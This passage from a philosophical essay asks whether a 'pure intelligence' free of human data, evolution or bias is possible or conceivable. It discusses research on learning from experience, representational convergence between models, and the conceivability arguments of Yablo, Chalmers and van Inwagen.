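David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton want to extend this approach beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They propose systems that learn mostly by acting over long periods and observing what happens. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of the system's plan.

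"Welcome to the Era of Experience" illustrates the danger of imitation with physics. A system that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained events as the work of spirits. To do better, it would have needed to make predictions and find out that they were wrong. The example is persuasive about knowledge of the world, because agreement among people cannot correct an error they all share. It is less clear that a system could begin by testing predictions, without first learning from people. People took thousands of years to get from spirits to modern physics, and a system that ignored their writings would have to repeat much of that work.

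Patel describes Sutton's wider hope as a system that learns about everything from scratch, as animals seem to. Karpathy replies that animals do not start from scratch, because evolution built so much into them before birth. He calls the first stage of a language model's training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives the model a starting point.

The systems built so far mostly learn from both human data and their own experience. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs from human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that invents its own programming problems and tries to solve them while another program checks the answers. The model scored higher on average in tests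 of coding and mathematics than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of human examples. However, it started as a language model already trained on human text.

Researchers can also automate the learning method itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar, Silver and colleagues used a computer to search for a better rule for learning from rewards. The rule it found outperformed human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari video games. People still chose the games, and the games' designers had decided what counted as a good score.

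Each of these projects removes a different human contribution. None of the resulting systems combines the breadth of a language model with AlphaZero's independence from human examples.

### Do different systems come to represent the world alike?

A system that learned nothing from human examples might still come to think about the world as we do, because it would be learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the world they record corresponds to the objects.

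A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. Points in two networks are not directly comparable, but we can ask whether the networks agree about which things are close together. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. They took a picture and found the pictures nearest to it in a vision model.
2. They took its caption and found the captions nearest to it in a language model.
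3. They counted how many of these neighbours matched.
4. They averaged the result over all the pictures.

Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, although the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours match on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01 among 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also resembled one another more.

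"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. As an example, the paper shows that networks arrange colours much as human vision does, whether they learn from text or from pictures.

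*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence comes from coarse overall comparisons, which miss the fine distinctions where agreement is more likely to fail. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise as networks get bigger, even if the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above this baseline.

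The correction greatly weakened the evidence that different networks arrange points in the same overall way. On one common measure of similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks place the same things near each other but differ in how far apart they place them.

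Other researchers dispute this interpretation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement about which items are connected extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but that agreement about exact distances is much weaker. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this measure mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours. They also argue that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, so large-scale convergence remains an open question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern among language models, with strong agreement overall and weaker agreement about neighbours.

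Agreement between models also depends on the size of the test. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, vision and language models agreed less about a fixed, small number of nearest neighbours. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might pick out cars in the same pose, while the language model picks out captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues think at least part of the drop occurs because a larger collection makes the test stricter. The ten nearest pictures out of a million are all very similar, so it is much harder for two models to choose the same ten.

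*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we cannot tell whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until someone specifies which differences between two representations count. That seems right, because the standard could be loose enough that almost any two networks have matching representations, or strict enough that almost none do.

### The world or shared human data?

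If networks trained on the same data converge, they might only have become better at learning its quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that agreement between models trained on different data is therefore better evidence about the world, and agreement between vision and language models is better still.

But people made both the pictures and the text. The computer scientist Alexei Efros told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain similar information by design, whereas most things we see are hard to put into words. People also choose what to photograph, and they photograph weddings much more often than gravel. Even the colour result may partly reflect human vision, since ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because of how human eyes work.

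AI models may also converge because their designs are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that they were more alike before training, with a similarity of 0.864, than after it, at 0.612. It attributes what the trained models share to their common architecture and the statistics of human language. This doesn't explain similarities between vision models and language models. But Huh and colleagues accept that researchers often try to build systems that resemble humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

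*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) supports shared structure but says that fully separating the effect of the world from that of shared data "remains an open question". A fairer test would use data that people had neither selected nor recorded in formats suited to human senses. For example, researchers could compare a network trained on radio signals from space with one trained on continuous sonar from the sea floor. Even these networks might share very little structure, because their data would cover different parts of the world.

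The cause of this convergence affects how alien a pure intelligence could be. If models converge because they learn about the same world, a mind that had never encountered human data might still sort things much as we do, which would support Minsky's view that aliens would share many of our ideas. If they converge because they learn from human data, we can infer little about such a mind from them. Learning about the same world could also lead machines to agree with one another but not with us. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could learn the same distinction even if humans had no adequate way to describe it.

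### What a test score can show

A high score on a difficult test might seem to show that a system is a pure intelligence. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into simple game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal.

A system that did well on such a test would be reaching goals in situations nobody had explained to it, which is close to the usual definitions of intelligence. If it had no biological ancestors, it would be an actual instance of pure intelligence, at least in the origin sense, and Leibniz accepted actual instances as proof of possibility. But its score would not measure how much it owed to people, who did evolve, and a person with the same score would still be a product of evolution.

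Scores are also weak evidence about a system's limits. A system with a small working memory might score as well as one with a large memory if the software around it stores notes.

A high score is evidence against purity in the bare sense, because a system without inductive bias could not learn the rules of a new game by playing it.

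## Can such a mind be conceived without an example, and would that show it is possible?

Every undisputed example of a mind evolved on Earth. People disagree about whether AI systems have minds, and most of these systems learned from human writing. This makes it hard to tell which features every mind must have and which ones known minds share only because of their common history.

Suppose a woman grows up in a village where every clock has a pendulum. She might conclude that a clock needs a pendulum and something that changes at a predictable rate. Only the belief about pendulums is false, but she could examine every clock in the village without finding this out. She would find out as soon as she saw a wristwatch. We have no example of a mind without a body or needs, so we can't check our beliefs about what minds require in the same way.

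One response is to assume that we are not special. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) do this for consciousness, using a principle that Nautilus summarises as saying that Earthlings are more likely to be mediocre than exceptional. They argue that we should give aliens and robots the same kinds of behavioural and cognitive tests, and attribute consciousness to both if they do equally well. This is a reason not to treat flesh and blood as special. It helps less with pure intelligence, because the principle is about what is typical, and another kind of mind could be possible even if nearly all the minds in the universe evolved.

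### Bakshi's test of necessity

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) accepts that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study, and proposes a test to separate the properties that general intelligence requires from those that are merely human. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A property counts as necessary if a system without it would fall short of this definition in "some non-trivial class of domains".

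To apply the test, we have to know what a system without the property could do, and sometimes we can work this out by argument. Someone who only watches a barometer and the sky can learn that the needle falls before storms. But she can't learn whether holding the needle up would prevent a storm, because her observations fit both the theory that the needle causes storms and the theory that low pressure causes storms and moves the needle. So no mind, whatever its history, can work out the effects of its actions from correlations alone. It needs experiments or prior assumptions about causes. This supports Bakshi's claim that general intelligence requires causal reasoning.

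Other items on his list lack such an argument. To support the claim that intelligence requires taking part in a culture, he cites small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had. But those skills were lost when the people who had them died. A mind that never died and forgot nothing might build up the same knowledge alone. To find out, we would need an example of such a mind or a theory of minds that did not come from studying people.

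Bakshi admits that his test is easier to state than to carry out, and that his case for the necessity of causal reasoning is stronger than his case for embodiment or social intelligence. His results illustrate the difficulty. He reduced 30 candidate requirements to 23 by merging overlapping ones or dividing their content among others, and he does not report removing any because it was merely human.

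The test also seems too strict. A mind that could not smell would do badly at a non-trivial class of tasks, such as blending perfumes, but we would not say that general intelligence requires a sense of smell.

### Reasoning without an example

The most familiar way to imagine a pure intelligence is to start with a human and take things away. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the Pentagon builds a superintelligent computer for military strategy, but it loses interest and gives philosophical lectures instead. A fictional foreword explains that Golem has no emotions and imitates them only to make itself easier to understand.

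Golem still prefers philosophy to war, and it thinks its audience is worth addressing. Lem does not have to explain where these preferences come from, because readers are used to lecturers who have them. Subtraction can therefore leave human traits in place without anyone noticing. It can also remove something the remaining traits depended on, and a story will not reveal the mistake, because an author can write that the machine went on thinking. For this kind of reason, Bakshi uses science fiction only as a source of hypotheses and looks elsewhere for evidence.

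Another approach is to idealise, as physicists do. Nobody has built a plane without friction, but a physicist can keep polishing a real one and watch the time a block takes to slide down it approach her prediction for a frictionless plane. We can treat some mental limits the same way. Engineers can double a machine's memory several times and see how its performance changes, which gives them some idea of what a much larger memory would do.

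Idealisation fails when it removes something that the thing being idealised depends on. A car coasts further with less friction in its bearings, but without friction between its tyres and the road, it cannot start, steer or stop. A mind's built-in assumptions may be more like the friction at the tyres, since a learner with no such assumptions cannot generalise at all.

Formal models avoid this problem because their definitions specify exactly what they include. AIXI, for example, is a consistent description of an agent, although no computer could run it. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy models every mind as a program, and therefore as a whole number, since computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s. He argues that there are infinitely many minds, because we can copy a mind that has a favourite number, increase that number by one, and repeat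 this forever.

On this view, we could list every possible mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode one. If a pure intelligence is possible and is a program, it will be on the list, but we would need a way to recognise it. Yampolskiy points out that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. The model also assumes that minds are programs, so anyone who thinks that a mind has to be alive has no reason to accept it. A formal model can show that a description is consistent without showing that it describes a mind.

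Finally, we can compare minds that evolved separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless solve puzzles, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Crows are more closely related to us, but they make tools without the six-layered neocortex that mammals have. These animals show that an animal can be clever without a brain organised like a human's.

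Such comparisons are better evidence of what minds don't need than of what they do need. Octopuses and crows, like humans, have bodies, need to eat and evolved by natural selection. If a thousand separately evolved intelligent species all had drives, the reason could be that intelligence requires drives, or only that animals without drives die young.

### Maps of possible minds

In 1984, the computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers explore "the space of possible minds". Ball (2022) quotes him as saying that we must abandon the idea of a single major boundary between things with and without minds. Sloman expected to find many discontinuities, and wanted to describe systems by what they can and cannot do. A thermostat, for example, responds to its surroundings but can't recognise a face or solve a problem.

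In later work, Sloman distinguished the space of possible designs from the space of "niches", or sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He did not expect any one design to be right, because different designs suit different niches and each involves trade-offs. This makes it less natural to picture a pure intelligence as what is left of a mind when we remove everything that suits it to a particular niche, because a design that suited no niche would not be good at anything.

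Shanahan, who imagined minds that split and merge, took up Sloman's phrase in an essay excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica*. His space of minds includes crows, octopuses, possible artificial minds, creatures that might have evolved on Earth under different conditions, and aliens, even if none exist. In a later talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans might occur separately in other minds. For example, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no feelings, much like Chalmers's Vulcans.

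A map of this kind can include combinations of features that are impossible. A chart of animals with body weight on one axis and leg thickness on the other would have a place for an elephant with a mosquito's legs, but the elephant's weight would break them. Similarly, we can write "very intelligent" on one axis and "no motivation" on another without knowing whether anything could have both features.

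In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) maps possible minds by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. A brick scores close to zero on both. He argues that the corner for things that are highly conscious but nothing like us is empty, and calls it the "void of inscrutability".

Shanahan asks where we should place a system whose behaviour is as complex as a human society's but makes no sense to us. He rejects the suggestion that it might be conscious in a way we could never detect. We learned to use words such as "conscious" while living among other people in a shared world, and he thinks these words have no application to something we could never meet in such a world. He therefore places the system near the brick, despite its complexity.

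Shanahan's reasoning explains why we could never have grounds for calling the system conscious. It doesn't clearly show that the system could not *be* conscious, unless we accept his view, taken from Wittgenstein, that there is no hidden fact about consciousness for us to miss. Someone in a coma, for example, may be conscious while nobody around her has any evidence of it. Shanahan could reply that she is human and that we know what evidence would change our minds. He also admits that his diagram is philosophically problematic and serves a rhetorical purpose.

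### Could we understand an alien mind?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On one common reading, this is because understanding what someone says depends on sharing enough of their way of life. For example, a visitor who had never heard of money could learn the words "I can't afford it" without understanding why people say them.

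The lion may be a poor example, because we too get hungry and tired and protect our young. A mind with no body or needs would have less in common with us than a lion does. But it might share our arithmetic, and if it proved theorems, we could follow the proofs, though we might have no idea why it proved them.

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of a language that is completely untranslatable into our own. If a stranger says the same word whenever it rains, we take the word to mean rain, which assumes that she notices the rain and is usually right about it. If no assumption of this kind ever worked, we would have no reason to think she was speaking rather than just making noises.

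Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They cannot understand relativity, and they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to understand. The example shows that some thoughts could be beyond us, but it does not refute Davidson, because nine-year-olds can understand a great deal of what adults say. A pure intelligence could have ideas we will never grasp, but if we could make no sense of anything it did, we would have no reason to call it intelligent.

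Nagel's best-known argument, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), is about experience. Bats find their way by listening to echoes, a sense unlike any of ours. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but they learn only what it would be like for *them* to behave as a bat does. Nagel concludes that there may be facts about experience that human concepts cannot capture.

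Colin McGinn went further in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it, as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. He thinks we may be closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because we can observe our experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses. If he is right, we might know everything about how a machine was built and still be unable to explain why it was or wasn't conscious.

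A mind with more possible states than a human mind is not necessarily beyond our understanding, so Yampolskiy is wrong to infer from the number of states that some minds must be. He says that one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output. An odometer with enough wheels has more possible states than a brain, yet anyone who understands how one wheel turns the next can predict what it will show after another mile. A mind with an enormous number of states might be incomprehensible, but only if those states follow no pattern that we can grasp.

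### Imagining an experience and describing a mind

Nagel's and McGinn's arguments concern whether we can imagine or explain an experience, so they do not show that a description of an alien mind is inconsistent. Nobody can picture a cube in four dimensions, but we can work out that it has 16 corners. A line has two ends, a square four corners and a cube eight, so each extra dimension doubles the number. Similarly, zoologists can describe how a bat locates a moth even though they cannot imagine what the echoes are like for the bat.

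We can also imagine something vividly even when its description is inconsistent. For example, it is easy to imagine the shop, razor and customers of a barber who shaves all the men in his village who do not shave themselves, and no one else. But no such barber could exist, because he would have to shave himself if he didn't, and could not shave himself if he did.

Whether we can imagine a pure intelligence's inner life is weak evidence about whether such a mind is possible. Our sense of what we can imagine may also change. Yetter-Chappell (2025) argues in *Low-Res Consciousness* that experiences can be much more schematic than we might suppose, leaving open details that seem to need settling. A pencil sketch of a man in a coat, for example, can leave open the coat's colour. If an experience can leave details open in a similar way, a mind's experience might contain far less than ours without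 being a faded version of it.

*Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay by Rao, shows what happens when these questions are treated as one. Rao argues that special fears of superintelligent AI are as nonsensical as fears of ghosts. He thinks words such as "intelligence" and "intention" are anchored only if there is something it is like to be the thing they describe. On his account, people who fear AI notice that a program looks many moves ahead in Go, imagine one that looks further, and call it a superintelligence without showing that there is anything it is like to be that program. He points out that a printed bus timetable also "thinks" a thousand moves ahead.

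The timetable is a good objection to measuring intelligence by counting moves, but we can explain what the timetable lacks without mentioning experience. It cannot find another route if a road closes. A system that could do that, and could also make other plans, notice when they failed and invent new tools, would be intelligent on the usual definitions whether or not it felt anything. It could also be dangerous. A robot that worked out how to open every safe in a city would worry the banks even if they were certain that it had no experiences.

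A commenter on Rao's essay makes a similar point. The commenter lists abilities such as planning and invention, and asks whether Rao thinks that nobody could build a machine with them or that such a machine would be harmless. Rao allows that an AI with a body and structured experience of the world might develop a point of view, but he considers the whole scenario about as likely as discovering ghosts. His argument works better against people who describe what a superintelligence would feel or resent. As another commenter remarks, imagined superintelligences tend to be monsters with a few human traits, magnified and without the other traits that normally keep them in check.

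### Yablo on what counts as conceiving

Philosophers disagree about whether a seemingly consistent description of a pure intelligence is evidence that such a mind is possible.

Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), holds that we find something conceivable when we can imagine a situation that we take to make it true. Failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If we imagine a computer printing a counterexample while mathematicians applaud, we have imagined only that people believe the conjecture is false, unless we can say which number it is and see that no two primes add up to it. Yablo calls such a claim undecidable, neither conceivable nor inconceivable.

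Pure intelligence in the origin sense seems conceivable by this standard. We can imagine engineers building a machine from raw materials, and the machine learning unfamiliar games, repairing bridges and changing its plans when they fail. Some versions of the limits sense are conceivable too, such as a machine that also keeps 50 premises in view at once and never ages. But if we add that it solves the halting problem for every program by running a program of its own, the case is like that of the applauding mathematicians, because no program can do this.

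Pure intelligence in the bare sense, a mind with intelligence and nothing else, is hard to imagine in any detail. We can picture a newspaper reporting that a laboratory has built one, but to picture the mind itself we have to say what it does. As soon as we describe it working on a proof or learning from experience, we have given it a goal or an inductive bias. It is easier to imagine a mind without a body or feelings, since we can describe every step of a proof without mentioning either.

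Yablo accepts that conceiving can mislead. Ancient astronomers could conceive of the morning star existing without the evening star because they did not know that both were Venus. But he thinks that anyone who doubts a particular case should say what the person conceiving it has overlooked. Supporters of teleosemantics can do this for the origin sense by arguing that a machine with no history of selection would have no thoughts, however well it repaired bridges. They then have to defend that theory, since the answer depends on whether it is true.

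### Chalmers on ideal reasoning

David Chalmers, in *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002), distinguishes several senses of "conceivable". Something is *negatively* conceivable if we cannot rule it out by reasoning, and *positively* conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Either judgment may be *prima facie*, based on how things seem at first, or *ideal*, meaning that it would survive perfect reasoning.

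| | Prima facie | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | We have not noticed a contradiction | There is no contradiction for anyone to find |
| Positive | We seem to be able to imagine it | We could fill in the details forever without trouble |

A village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves is prima facie conceivable, but not ideally conceivable, because enough reflection reveals a contradiction. Goldbach's conjecture and its denial are both prima facie negatively conceivable, meaning that we can't rule out either one on initial reflection, even though one of them is necessarily false.

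Chalmers argues that ideal positive conceivability implies possibility, as long as we carefully describe what we conceive. When we seem to conceive of gold with atomic number 78, a metal that looks and behaves as we imagine is possible, and our mistake is to call it gold. The same reasoning applies to the origin sense. If having ancestors is part of the hidden nature of thinking, a machine like the one that repairs bridges is still possible, and our only mistake would be to say that it thinks.

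In the limits sense, prima facie and ideal conceivability can differ greatly. Laplace's all-predicting intellect seemed conceivable for well over a century before Wolpert showed that no such intellect could exist inside a universe. We can be much more confident that a mind with ten times our working memory is ideally conceivable, because it is hard to see where a contradiction could come from.

The bare sense defines the mind mostly by what it lacks, so such a mind is easy to conceive of negatively. Kant gave the same reason for claiming so little about his intuitive understanding. The mind is harder to conceive of positively, and if it has to learn from experience, its lack of assumptions makes the description contradictory. Chalmers's pure thinkers are easier to conceive of positively because they keep concepts and ways of reasoning, and perhaps a wish to do mathematics. If they keep that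 wish, they are not pure in the bare sense.

Conceivability can also give awkward results about consciousness. Many people can conceive of a lifeless machine that has experiences, and also of the same machine working in exactly the same way without them. If both are possible, then neither being alive nor working in a certain way is what makes a thing conscious, so biological naturalism and functionalism are both false as accounts of the nature of consciousness. Chalmers can accept this, but defenders of those views will say that one of the two descriptions would not survive ideal reasoning. None of us is an ideal reasoner, so we can't settle the matter by trying harder to conceive of the two cases.

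### Van Inwagen on remote possibilities

Peter van Inwagen, in *Modal Epistemology* (1998), doubts that we know much about possibilities far removed from ordinary life. He accepts that we know everyday possibilities, for example that a table could have been on the other side of the room. He compares our sense of what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works well for nearby objects and badly for very distant ones.

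One of van Inwagen's examples is transparent iron. We can easily picture a clear sheet and call it iron, but to imagine transparent iron in Yablo's sense, we would have to imagine iron atoms arranged so that light could pass through a solid sheet of them, along with laws of physics that allowed this. Hardly anyone could do so, and van Inwagen concludes that we do not know whether transparent iron is possible.

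His doubts weaken the origin sense least. Engineers already build machines that learn, so we can examine what those machines do instead of relying on imagination. Modest versions of the limits sense are also close to everyday life, because people routinely add memory to computers. Enlarging human working memory is more doubtful, since we would need to know which changes to the brain would enlarge it and what else they would affect.

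A pure intelligence in the bare sense is like van Inwagen's example of transparent iron. We can name it, but we cannot explain how it would work, such as how a mind with no preferences would choose its next thought. Van Inwagen's scepticism applies equally to people who declare such a mind impossible because they cannot imagine one, since they are also relying on intuition about possibilities far from ordinary experience.

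We might still find out whether such a mind is possible, even if we don't know today. A film of iron a few billionths of a metre thick lets some light through, though it is far from a clear iron window. We know this because physicists studied how metals absorb light, and we could not have learned it just by imagining clear sheets of iron.
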